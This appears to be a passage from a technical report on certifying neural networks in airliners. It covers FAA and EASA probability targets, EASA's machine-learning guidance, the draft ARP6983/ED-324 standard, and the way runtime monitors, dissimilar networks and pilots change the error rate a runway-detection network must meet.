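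The numbers also apply only to what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. The FAA does not define the term, but a relay with a known failure rate clearly qualifies. In 1988 the FAA did not count software as one of these contributors and excluded it from the circular's methods.

A neural network falls between the two. Engineers can measure its error rate, but that rate depends on the images it receives in service. A relay's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but engineers can often describe those with a few quantities, such as temperature and vibration. No such short list describes everything a camera might see.

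### The 2024 rule and its European counterpart

The FAA published its latest amendment to section 25.1309 on August 27, 2024, and it took effect on September 26. The amendment put the ban on catastrophic single failures into the section itself. In earlier circulars, the FAA had written only that it would not "usually" or "in general" accept such failures as extremely improbable. The amendment also added the hazardous class, definitions of the probability terms and limits on hidden failures. It left the numerical targets for the severity classes in the circular, which is not binding, so 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is still not a legal limit.

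EASA had adopted similar criteria in January 2020. A manufacturer that wants approval in both the United States and Europe must satisfy both authorities, and almost every organization that commented on the FAA's proposal asked for closer agreement between the two sets of criteria. The severity classes and probability targets now match, but the FAA lists several remaining differences. For example, EASA's rule on hidden failures refers to "redundancy", while the FAA uses "fault tolerance" because it thought manufacturers might read "redundancy" as requiring a particular design. EASA's definition of a hazardous condition refers to "occupants" and the FAA's to "persons", although EASA's guidance also covers people outside the airplane.

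EASA and the FAA differ more substantially on jammed flight controls. EASA exempts jams only from the ban on catastrophic single failures. The FAA also exempts them from the probability targets, because it considers their numerical probabilities impractical to determine. A separate rule instead requires manufacturers to show that the airplane can still fly and land safely with a control jammed in any position it normally reaches. Any further failures that would prevent this must have a combined probability of no more than one in a thousand.

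The FAA treats some evacuation equipment similarly. Too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

These exemptions are a possible precedent for neural networks. If regulators decided that nobody could determine how often a network would give a wrong output, they could require manufacturers to assume that it will and to show that the airplane survives. However, the precedent has a gap just before touchdown, when a wrong runway position would be most dangerous. Manufacturers do not have to assume a jam then if they have minimized the risk as far as practical.

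## What EASA, the FAA and the standards bodies now ask for

EASA and the FAA apply their existing probability targets to failure conditions, whatever technology contributes to them, and have set no separate target for neural networks. But both authorities want statistical evidence of how often a network is wrong, which they do not ask for with ordinary software. EASA has described how such evidence could be used in a safety assessment, while the FAA works this out with each manufacturer. An industry committee is drafting a standard that both authorities could accept.

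### EASA's concept paper

The most detailed guidance is EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024), a 283-page concept paper. It contains objectives for manufacturers and, for many of those objectives, methods that EASA expects to accept. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, so it is not binding by itself.

EASA makes the objectives binding on individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements an authority adds when its rules do not cover a novel feature. After applicants proposed to build neural networks into their systems, EASA wrote *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition that supplements the rules for small airplanes. It requires an applicant to show compliance with each applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. EASA's stated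 reason was that the small-airplane rules did not deal adequately with explainability and ethics. It left the existing requirement on failures and their probabilities unchanged.

In the concept paper, EASA sorts applications into AI levels by how much authority the pilot or other user keeps. The examples below are EASA's, except for the runway outline.

| AI level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
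|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers, analyzes or presents information | Full | Runway outline on a pilot's display |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the user's direction | Full | Automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |

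EASA deferred Level 3, in which the system has full authority and a human either intervenes only after an alert or takes no part.

The AI level does not depend on severity. A runway outline is always Level 1A, but in the earlier example a misleading outline was a major failure condition when the pilot could easily check it and a hazardous one in poor visibility. Severity determines the development assurance level, which EASA restricts. For now, it will accept learned components (EASA's "AI/ML constituents") only if each piece of their software and hardware is at Level C or below. Its reasons are that operating experience is limited and that there is no accepted way yet to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels.

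If nothing else in the design reduced the demands on the network, EASA would accept the runway outline where the pilot can easily check it, but not in poor visibility. It would not accept the automatic landing system.

EASA is stricter about unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels. It accepts such components only at Level D, partly because methods for bounding their errors are less mature. It has postponed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. A manufacturer may not lower the assurance level of one item inside a learned component, for example by arguing that conventional software filters the network's output, but it may give different levels to separate learned components in the same system.

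### Learning assurance

Within these limits, EASA wants manufacturers to follow a process it calls learning assurance. Like ordinary development assurance, it is meant to find and correct developers' errors. EASA adds that the learned component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and work well enough on new inputs. Ordinary development assurance has no such performance level, because developers expect finished software to meet its requirements.

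The developers first set requirements for the data and check the data against them. They then train the network and measure its performance on separate data. Finally, they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because engineers usually train networks on powerful machines with software that is unsuitable for an aircraft. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn that moving a network to the aircraft's computer can introduce subtle differences in behavior. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which all have an interest in how the rules turn out.

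EASA also wants explanations suited to the people who use them. Engineers, authorities and accident investigators need to trace how the network produced a result, while pilots need only what helps them use it. EASA accepts that manufacturers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. It lets them use additional safeguards to address the remaining risk, but not to make up for an incomplete safety assessment.

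### Where EASA wants a probability

For conventional systems, EASA starts from the premise that the "reliability of a given piece of software is not quantified per se", so it relies on development assurance instead of a failure rate.

EASA departs from this practice for learned components. When a manufacturer needs a quantitative safety assessment, EASA says that "performance metrics should provide a conservative estimation of the probability of occurrence" of the component's failure modes (the ways it can fail). In a footnote, it says that the metrics should yield "empirical probabilities of each failure mode relevant for the safety assessment", without limiting this to quantitative assessments.

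A component limited to Level C will mostly contribute to major failure conditions, which often need no numerical analysis. A manufacturer might therefore get a neural network approved without entering its error rate in a fault tree. The manufacturer would still have to measure the network's performance, and would need its probability of error if the network and other equipment could together cause a hazardous condition.

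EASA gives an example procedure in nine steps. Applied to the runway detector, it would go roughly like this:

1. The team describes what goes into and comes out of the network, and what the conventional software around it does.
2. It lists the failure modes, such as missing the runway or putting it in the wrong place.
3. It chooses a metric for each, such as the share of images in which the calculated position is more than 10 meters off, and sets a provisional threshold.
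4. It works out how the metric translates into a probability for the failure mode.
5. It estimates how much worse the network might perform on new images and adds a margin.
6. It translates the metric into a probability again, with the margin included.
7. It analyzes how the surrounding software changes this probability, for example by rejecting a position that jumps between two images.
8. It looks for conditions in which errors are frequent, such as a low sun, and restricts the use or changes the design.
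9. It turns the results into safety requirements.

For the margin, EASA suggests adding a bound on the generalization gap, which is the difference between the network's error on the data used to develop it and its expected error on new data:

expected error in use ≤ measured error + bound on the gap

If the network misplaces the runway in 1 of 10,000 development images and the bound on the gap is 1 in 1,000, the team has to assume 11 misplaced runways in 10,000 images, 10 of which come from the bound. When the bound is too large to be useful, EASA suggests constraining the training further to tighten it, or changing the system's design.

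EASA warns that these errors are averages. A network with an acceptable average could still fail in most images with glare, so the team has to look for such conditions separately.

EASA also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for example when the training data include few landings into a low sun, and developers can reduce it by adding suitable data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and some of it always remains. EASA relies on learning assurance for epistemic uncertainty. It wants manufacturers to assess how aleatory uncertainty affects the whole system and to allow for those effects in any quantitative assessment.

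This partly answers whether wrong outputs are more like failures or bugs. EASA treats gaps in the data much like bugs, and noise more like the random failure of a part. The distinction is hard to apply to an individual mistake, though. A network may misplace a runway in glare because its training data had too few images with glare, because the glare overwhelmed the camera's sensor, or both. The measured error rate includes the mistake whatever its cause.

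EASA acknowledges that "relating the notion of probability in AI/ML with safety analyses is challenging" and needs further investigation, and refers to the white paper by Delseny and colleagues. Meanwhile, it still expects the risk from introducing AI to be no higher than the risk from an equivalent traditional system, and expects manufacturers to keep checking their assumptions against in-service data.

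### From concept paper to regulation

EASA is now turning the concept paper into regulation, largely because of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. These apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI in safety components.

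EASA set out its plan in the terms of reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency will first write a general framework based on Issue 02, with guidance and acceptable ways to comply. It will then adapt the rules for the aviation fields named in Article 108, and finally those for other fields, such as aerodromes. The task covers 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks.

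EASA published the first proposal, a notice of proposed amendment (NPA 2025-07), for comment on November 10, 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA said that it would initially limit the criticality of AI systems and would not allow them to keep learning in operation.

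According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial post on the drone-regulation blog 120magl, the draft covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems that could fail catastrophically. EASA reportedly ranks hazards from H1 to H5 and expresses their likelihood per operational hour, with "extremely improbable" meaning less than one in a billion. If this is accurate, EASA has kept the familiar target in its AI rules, but the target still applies to the hazard rather than the network. The draft may also be less strict than the concept paper, in which EASA rules out components at Level B as well as Level A.

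The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, opposes giving AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, which would rule out much of what EASA allows at Level 2. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot follow their inputs, processing and decisions.

The consultation lasted three months. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, and EASA told Halldale that it would connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations. When EASA (2026) described its recent AI work to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, it listed NPA 2025-07 but reported neither a decision on it nor the publication of a second proposal. The specifications therefore appear to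 have still been a draft then, with no formal connection to the airworthiness rules.

In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by August 12 (EASA, 2026). It would extend the technical guidance to Level 3 applications, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit facts and rules.

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act and the basic aviation regulation to make the AI Act's rules simpler to apply.

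### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA's main document is its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) describe it as a strategy that does not yet contain detailed certification rules. The FAA wants manufacturers to use existing rules and methods unless these are clearly inadequate. An airliner with a neural network must therefore meet the same probability targets as any other airliner.

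The FAA plans to begin with narrow functions of low criticality, such as Level D systems that advise pilots. It also hopes to learn from lower-risk operations, including experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. At first it will approve only "learned" AI, whose training is finished, and not "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The agency advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because designers and developers must remain accountable for it.

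When existing methods are not enough, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to record how a particular project can comply. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained network that applicants should turn into requirements:

- **Precision:** how closely the network's outputs match the expected outputs in the data used to build it.
- **Behavior:** what the network does both inside and outside its operating domain.
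- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error when the network makes predictions.
- **Level of confidence:** "a quantitative statistical assessment of how good the model output calculation is".
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The applicant then has to show that the network installed in the aircraft meets those requirements. Expected error and level of confidence are numerical, but Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report any values that the FAA requires. A manufacturer would have to work out an acceptable error for its own system and persuade the FAA to agree.

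Collins Aerospace has taken a simple neural network through this process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a suitable altitude to the pilot, using a small network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a Level D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence at little risk. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability.

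The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how the network can comply. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements.

The project shows that a neural network can pass through the existing process, but it was an easy case because Level D does not require the manufacturer to calculate a probability. Developers can also use the original algorithm to compute the right answer for any test input, which they cannot do for a task like finding runways in camera images. The account comes partly from Collins, where Cofer works, and covers the agreed method of compliance rather than the network's record in service.

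### The draft industry standard

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that develops aviation standards, has been working on machine learning since 2019. Its planned standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, would fit between ARP4754B and the software and hardware standards DO-178C and DO-254. All three existing standards would continue to apply.

The SAE International and EUROCAE committee described its draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), to the FAA in August 2025. The first edition will cover only supervised learning with weights that do not change in service, up to Level C. Manufacturers cannot use it if the functional hazard assessment leads to a higher level.

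The limit for aircraft therefore matches EASA's. For air traffic control, the committee includes systems at software assurance level 2 (SWAL 2), which EASA excludes in Issue 02. The committee also left human factors and information security out of the first edition.

The committee treats failure probabilities differently from EASA. It regards a network in service as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and holds that only the hardware running the network fails at random. But the committee also writes that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

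These two positions are compatible if a network counts as correct once it reaches its performance threshold. Suppose the requirement allows the runway detector to misplace the runway in one image per thousand. A network with exactly that error rate would count as correct, but the aircraft's safety assessment would still have to account for the errors. EASA's conservative probability for each failure mode is one way to do so.

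In August 2025, the committee planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026. It was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot, had just opened a EUROCAE consultation, and expected to hold a second ballot in March 2026. In late October 2026, the working group's EUROCAE page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target date of December 31, 2026. EUROCAE plans to publish reports with supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027.

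The authorities might not accept the standard even after it is published. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried mainly about whether the standard would be ready in time for the rulemaking connected to the AI Act. EASA also insisted that it cover both aircraft and air traffic control. The FAA objected that the committee focused on the development process rather than on evaluating the finished network. The committee, which includes both authorities, had not agreed on any guidance for Levels A and B.

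### How far apart the authorities are

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "top-down, standards-first" and the American one "bottom-up, applications-first". The approaches do differ, but less so in current practice, because EASA also approves networks project by project for now, using special conditions where the FAA uses issue papers. The main difference is that a European applicant starts with a long list of published objectives, while an American applicant has to negotiate more of them.

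| | EASA | FAA | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current basis | Concept paper (2024) and special conditions | Roadmap (2024) and issue papers | Not yet published |
| Assurance level of the network | C or below at first | Low criticality at first, such as D | C or below |
| Type of learning | Supervised; unsupervised only at D | Finished before service | Supervised and finished before service |
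| Numerical evidence | Conservative probability for each failure mode if the safety assessment is quantitative | Expected error and confidence, with requirements for each project | Performance thresholds set for the system |

The FAA objects to the draft standard, although it accepts evidence about the development process for ordinary software. Ordinary software could be free of errors, but that argument doesn't apply to a network known to make them. Even a perfect record of how developers trained the network does not establish how often it will be wrong.

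A manufacturer that wants approval from both EASA and the FAA may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues believe the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They want the authorities to run joint pilot projects, accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement, and publish more detailed guidance for common uses.

### Approvals and projects so far

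Little has been published about approvals. The FAA's agreement with Collins is the clearest case, and it concerns an advisory function with at most minor failure conditions. EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several aircraft manufacturers and suppliers had applied, and that they expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA named no approved product in its September 2026 conference paper.

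The most ambitious uses are still examples or plans. EASA worked with the Swiss company Daedalean on a camera system that guides landings and with Boeing on automatic taxiing. In the concept paper, it tries out its objectives on both, but applies them only in part. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation from EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, also lists systems that detect other aircraft or warn of runway incursions, but does not state whether any has been approved.

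Systems with more authority may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. Level 2 would include the automatic landing system, for which the network's error rate matters most.

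## Choosing an architecture that limits what the network must prove

Designers can make a system fail less often than the neural network inside it by adding equipment that catches the network's mistakes, or a second network that must make the same mistake before any harm follows. The system's architecture, meaning its parts and how they connect, therefore determines how low an error rate they must prove for the network itself. Either addition helps only if it works when the network fails.

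### Dividing a target in a fault tree

Engineers divide a probability target by working down the fault tree from the failure condition. They list each minimal combination of events that would cause the failure condition, and the probabilities of these combinations must add up to no more than the target.

Suppose a misleading runway position is classed as hazardous, so its limit is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and five combinations of events can cause it. If the limit is divided equally among them, the combination that includes the network may occur at a rate of up to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. If the network's error can cause the misleading position by itself, the network's error rate must also stay within that limit. If the error causes it only when an independent safeguard also fails, and the safeguard fails one time in a hundred, the network's error rate can be as high as 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

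Durand and colleagues give an example of such an allocation in their illustrative hazard table, which lists runway detection as part of the function that provides the airplane's location. They classify an erroneous latitude as hazardous and limit its probability to 10⁻⁷ per approach, but they allow the network to miss the runway on one approach in 10,000. If every missed runway led to a wrong latitude, the conventional systems around the network would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 such errors.

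The calculations below assume one-hour flights and a network that gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 flight hours (10⁻⁴ per hour).

### A single channel

In the simplest design, the network has no monitor or backup, so the failure condition occurs as often as the network fails, at 10⁻⁴ per hour. That rate is acceptable for a minor condition, but ten times too high for a major one and 100,000 times too high for a catastrophic one.

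*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) compares several architectures for aircraft with learned functions. The researchers think a single channel might be acceptable where safety requirements are minimal, but probably not where they are moderate or higher. One reason is that engineers have no broadly accepted way to determine a learned component's failure rate. The paper mentions a 2020 claim to have determined one for an aviation application, but the people who made the claim did not publish a full explanation of their method.

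### A conventional monitor and a backup

A more promising design surrounds the network with conventional equipment. A runtime monitor checks the network's inputs, its outputs or both. If it detects a problem, a switch disconnects the network and a simpler function takes over. For the runway detector, that function might follow a radio beam or make the airplane climb away. Engineers call this pattern runtime assurance, and the standards body ASTM International published a standard practice for it, F3269, in 2021.

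If the monitor misses 1% of the network's failures, dangerous outputs get through at

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

This meets the limit for a major condition but is still ten times too high for a hazardous one. To reach 10⁻⁷, the monitor would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 failures.

The backup can fail too, and the monitor can raise false alarms. A fuller estimate is

P ≈ p·m + p·(1 − m)·b + f·b

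where p is the network's failure rate, m the share of failures the monitor misses, b the probability that the backup fails when needed, and f the rate of false alarms. Suppose b is 10⁻⁴. The second term is then about 10⁻⁸, which hardly matters. But if the monitor raises a false alarm once in a hundred hours, the third term is 10⁻⁶, and the total doubles. False alarms are therefore a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because each one makes the airplane depend on its backup.

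The pattern can also lower the assurance level the network needs. Fenn and colleagues describe a typical allocation in which a simple monitor meets Level A and the complex function it watches meets only Level C. Level C is also the highest level EASA now accepts for a learned component. They list three conditions for applying this to a network:

- The network itself must meet at least Level C.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions.
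- No failure of the network may disable the monitor.

They think physical or software separation could satisfy the last condition, but doubt that anyone can meet the other two. Read literally, the second condition rules out a monitor that misses 1% of failures, even if the resulting probability is low enough.

Designers must also decide where the learned component ends. Conventional software often resizes or filters an image before the network receives it. If the monitor uses the same processed image, an error in that software can corrupt the input to both. The designers must then either develop the software to the monitor's higher assurance level or give the monitor its own access to the original image.

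### What the monitor can recognize

A monitor can easily reject a runway position that jumps between two images or lies outside the airport. But these checks miss a more dangerous error, a position that is 20 meters too high and moves smoothly. To catch that error, the monitor needs the runway's true position. The airplane uses the network because conventional software cannot work out that position from the image.

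An independent source of position avoids this problem. For example, the monitor could compare the network's answer with a satellite position and a surveyed map of the runway. But the monitor can then be only as accurate as the satellite position, and it stops working if the satellite signal is lost, which may be when the airplane needs the camera most.

A monitor can use a separate sensor to check for conditions in which the network performs badly, such as low light, instead of checking the network's answer. Fenn and colleagues point out that developers must then understand those conditions well enough to satisfy the monitor's own assurance level. They also report that the designers of another architecture object to this approach because they expect the main system to have better perception than any monitor. Those designers would have the monitor use the main system's sensors, which means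 the two share a source of error.

Another option is an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs that differ from the training data. It might flag snow on the runway if the training images contained none. Many of these detectors are themselves learned, so the team has to establish the detector's error rate as well as the network's. The detector also doesn't help with images that look ordinary but that the network gets wrong. Fenn and colleagues call such inputs "surprises" and consider monitors for them hard to specify.

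The 1% in the calculation above must be the share of the network's failures that the monitor misses, which may be much higher than its miss rate in general tests. Suppose 10% of the network's failures occur in glare, where the monitor misses half of them, and it misses 1% of the rest. It then misses

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059

or about 6% of all failures, and dangerous outputs get through at 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

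Some designs adjust the network's output instead of rejecting it. One proposal from the car industry enlarges the box that a network draws around an object, by an amount based on how well its boxes matched the true ones in training. Its inventors proved that the enlarged box always contains the object, provided that the network's boxes match the true ones at least as well in use as they did in training. Fenn and colleagues explain that the method does not help when the network misses an object completely, because there is no box to enlarge.

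### When there is nothing safe to switch to

Detecting an error helps only if the airplane can then do something safer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 controls its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. Two programs run on different processors, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. Disconnecting is acceptable because backup procedures allow the crew to continue the flight and land safely. A Swedish railway system also uses two programs and turns the signals red if they disagree.

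Automatic landing has no safe default output in the last seconds before touchdown. If the monitor rejects the runway position then, it replaces a misleading output with no output, and that loss can also be hazardous or catastrophic.

Suppose the network fails on one landing in 10,000, its failures are spread evenly over the last three minutes, and the airplane has no safe alternative in the last ten seconds. About 5.6% of the failures then come too late for the monitor to help, a rate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ per landing. That is more than five times the rate at which a 99% effective monitor misses failures. The designers would need a second source of position data that the airplane can keep using until it has landed.

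### Two dissimilar networks

If two networks each fail at 10⁻⁴ per hour, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻⁸. If some of the failures have a common cause, the result is much worse. Let β be the share of each network's failures that also affect the other. Then

P(both fail) ≈ β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both networks fail, per hour |
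|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ |

If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the second network reduces the probability of failure only tenfold, instead of ten thousandfold. A third network would not help with a cause that affects all three. For a hazardous condition, the team would have to show that no more than about one failure in a thousand has a common cause.

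In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built a system of this kind to recognize airport signs. Three of them had argued in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a single network could meet Level D. The group now aimed to reach Level C by combining two Level D networks, for a version of the system that can warn the crew or brake automatically.

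The two networks were meant to be as different as possible. They had different designs and came from different developers, who used different programming languages. One was trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear and the other on images from X-Plane. The requirements also called for different electronic hardware.

A conventional comparator passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. To check the location, it divides the area where the networks' two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. The developers set the minimum ratio at 0.32 so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size can meet this threshold when slightly less than half of each overlaps the other. A stricter threshold would catch more errors, but the system would also withhold more correct answers.

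Dmitriev and colleagues compared their work with 23 additional objectives for Level C. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the networks instead of the final code. They could not meet the other five in the normal way, for example because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, so they used the two-network design as justification. That justification depends on the networks making different mistakes, but the developers did not measure how often both made the same one.

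Their design also leaves some common causes of failure. Both networks receive images from a forward-facing camera, so dirt on its lens could affect both. Both sets of training images follow the same written requirements, which list morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk, but not night. If the system had to work at night, both networks might lack the training to do so.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

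Engineers had hoped to get independent failures from ordinary software by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

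Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet on some tests, eight programs failed together.

Every program was correct on more than 99% of the tests. Even if all 27 had failed independently on 1% of the tests, eight would have failed together only about once in five billion tests. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, quotes the researchers' conclusion that they could reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

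The researchers had suspected that people working separately would still make similar mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Supporters of the method disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused them of misrepresenting it. The experiment covered one problem and used student programmers, so it does not give a value of β for flight software. But it does show that separate development alone does not justify multiplying failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that such software needs.

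Cost used to discourage developers from writing several versions. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with the method again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. If the same model writes every version, though, the versions may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Why networks fail together

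Two neural networks trained on the same images can make the same mistakes. If the images include no examples of a low sun, for instance, both networks may fail in that condition. Shared labeling errors are harder to notice. If the people who label the images consistently mark the wrong end of a painted area as the start of the runway, both networks learn the mistake, and a test with labels from the same people counts their wrong answers as correct.

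Separate images and labels do not remove the problem, because some scenes are difficult for any network. Suppose 1% of flights land in glare, each network fails on 1% of those flights, and neither fails otherwise. Each network then has an average failure rate of 10⁻⁴. Even if their failures in glare are independent, both fail on

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

of all flights. That is a hundred times more often than multiplying the two averages would suggest.

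A team can look for this by running both networks on the same labeled images. If each network is wrong on 100 of 10,000 images and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about one image. If both are wrong on 20, they share a fifth of their errors. The team should also check whether the two wrong answers agree, because a comparator catches only disagreements. This test measures fairly common errors, though, and the networks may share a different fraction of the rare errors that matter most.

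The FAA counts the joint failure of two networks as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they fail independently. A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however rare the failure is. The same applies to a network and its monitor, because the FAA wants manufacturers to look for causes that could disable both a system and its safeguard.

The FAA's examples of common causes include sensors that supply several systems, mistakes in requirements or design, and events outside the airplane. Manufacturers look for common causes in a common mode analysis, which checks whether events that the fault tree treats as independent are in fact independent. For two networks, this analysis would have to cover the training data and labels as well as the hardware and software.

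### Failures that nobody notices

A monitor can also break without anyone noticing, because even a healthy monitor gives no alerts while the network works correctly. The FAA calls this a latent failure and wants manufacturers to eliminate such failures where practical, for example by adding equipment that checks the monitor. Where they cannot, they must shorten the time a failure can stay hidden.

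One accepted way to do this is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1 in 1,000. For example, a monitor that breaks once in 100,000 hours needs a check at least every 100 hours. The manufacturer can also show instead that the failure never stays hidden for more than one flight, perhaps because the equipment tests itself each time it starts.

The rules are stricter if a hidden failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. The manufacturer must first show that adding more protection is impractical. The probability that the hidden failure is present must then be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the other failure may occur no more than about 10⁻⁵ times per hour. The combination must still meet the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so at least one of the two failures must be less likely than its own limit allows.

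The FAA illustrates this with a fault tree for a 2.5-hour flight. The probabilities of its seven failure combinations add up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the catastrophic limit, but three of the combinations break the rules on hidden failures. One of the three includes a part that fails at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and that mechanics check every 1,000 hours. The probability that it has already failed can reach 4 in 1,000, so they would have to check it every 250 hours to keep that probability within 1 in 1,000.

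A hidden monitor failure could leave a network unchecked in a role where the network's own failure would be catastrophic. In that case, if a wrong output counts as a failure, a network that fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour exceeds the limit in these rules by a factor of ten. A better monitor would not help, because the limit applies to the network once the monitor has already failed.

The 1% of network errors that a working monitor misses are harder to classify. The FAA's rule concerns parts that work at first and later fail in a way that a check can find. A monitor that cannot recognize a certain error has that weakness from delivery, and routine checks will not remove it. If the authority treated the weakness as a hidden failure, its probability of 1 in 100 would be ten times the rule's limit.

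### The pilot as backup

Designers can also rely on the pilot to notice the network's mistakes. Dmitriev and colleagues show how much this can change the requirements for their sign detector. They consider Level D sufficient if the system only shows signs to a pilot who is also looking outside. They assign Level C if it warns of danger or brakes automatically, and Level A or B if it guides the aircraft without a pilot.

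The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors, so a fault tree cannot treat the pilot like a monitor that catches a known fraction of the network's errors. If the network made 10⁻⁴ errors per hour and the pilot missed one in a hundred, dangerous errors would remain at 10⁻⁶ per hour. The fault tree can show only zero, which assumes the pilot catches every error, or the full 10⁻⁴, which assumes the pilot catches none.

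To claim zero, the manufacturer must show that the crew can handle the problem without neglecting other safety tasks and without exceptional skill or strength. If the crew depends on an alert, the manufacturer must also verify that the sensors and logic behind it are "sufficient to always detect the situations" in which it is needed. A monitor known to miss 1% of the network's errors does not meet that requirement.

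The FAA also wants alerts to come early enough for the crew to prevent a catastrophe, and wants designers to minimize false alerts. At the rates used above, a monitor that raises a false alarm once in a hundred hours would give the crew about a hundred false alerts for every real one. A manufacturer that relied on the pilot would have to test the crew's response with that many false alerts, because a pilot who expects a real failure in a simulator may react very differently.

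## Turning the budget into a requirement on the network

Once designers have chosen an architecture, they can read the network's failure budget off the fault tree, usually as a probability per flight hour or per flight. Developers test the network on individual images, so they have to convert this budget into a maximum error rate per image. This requires knowing how many images the network processes in each risky situation and how many wrong answers cause harm.

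### Defining the network's failure probability

In Pai's formula, a network's failure probability is the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs. He proves that this probability equals the generalization error if developers score each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0, so safety engineers and machine-learning developers can work with the same number.

The team first has to decide what counts as an error. For a network that detects airfield signs, Pai counts everything except a correct detection as a miss, including a box drawn in the wrong place.

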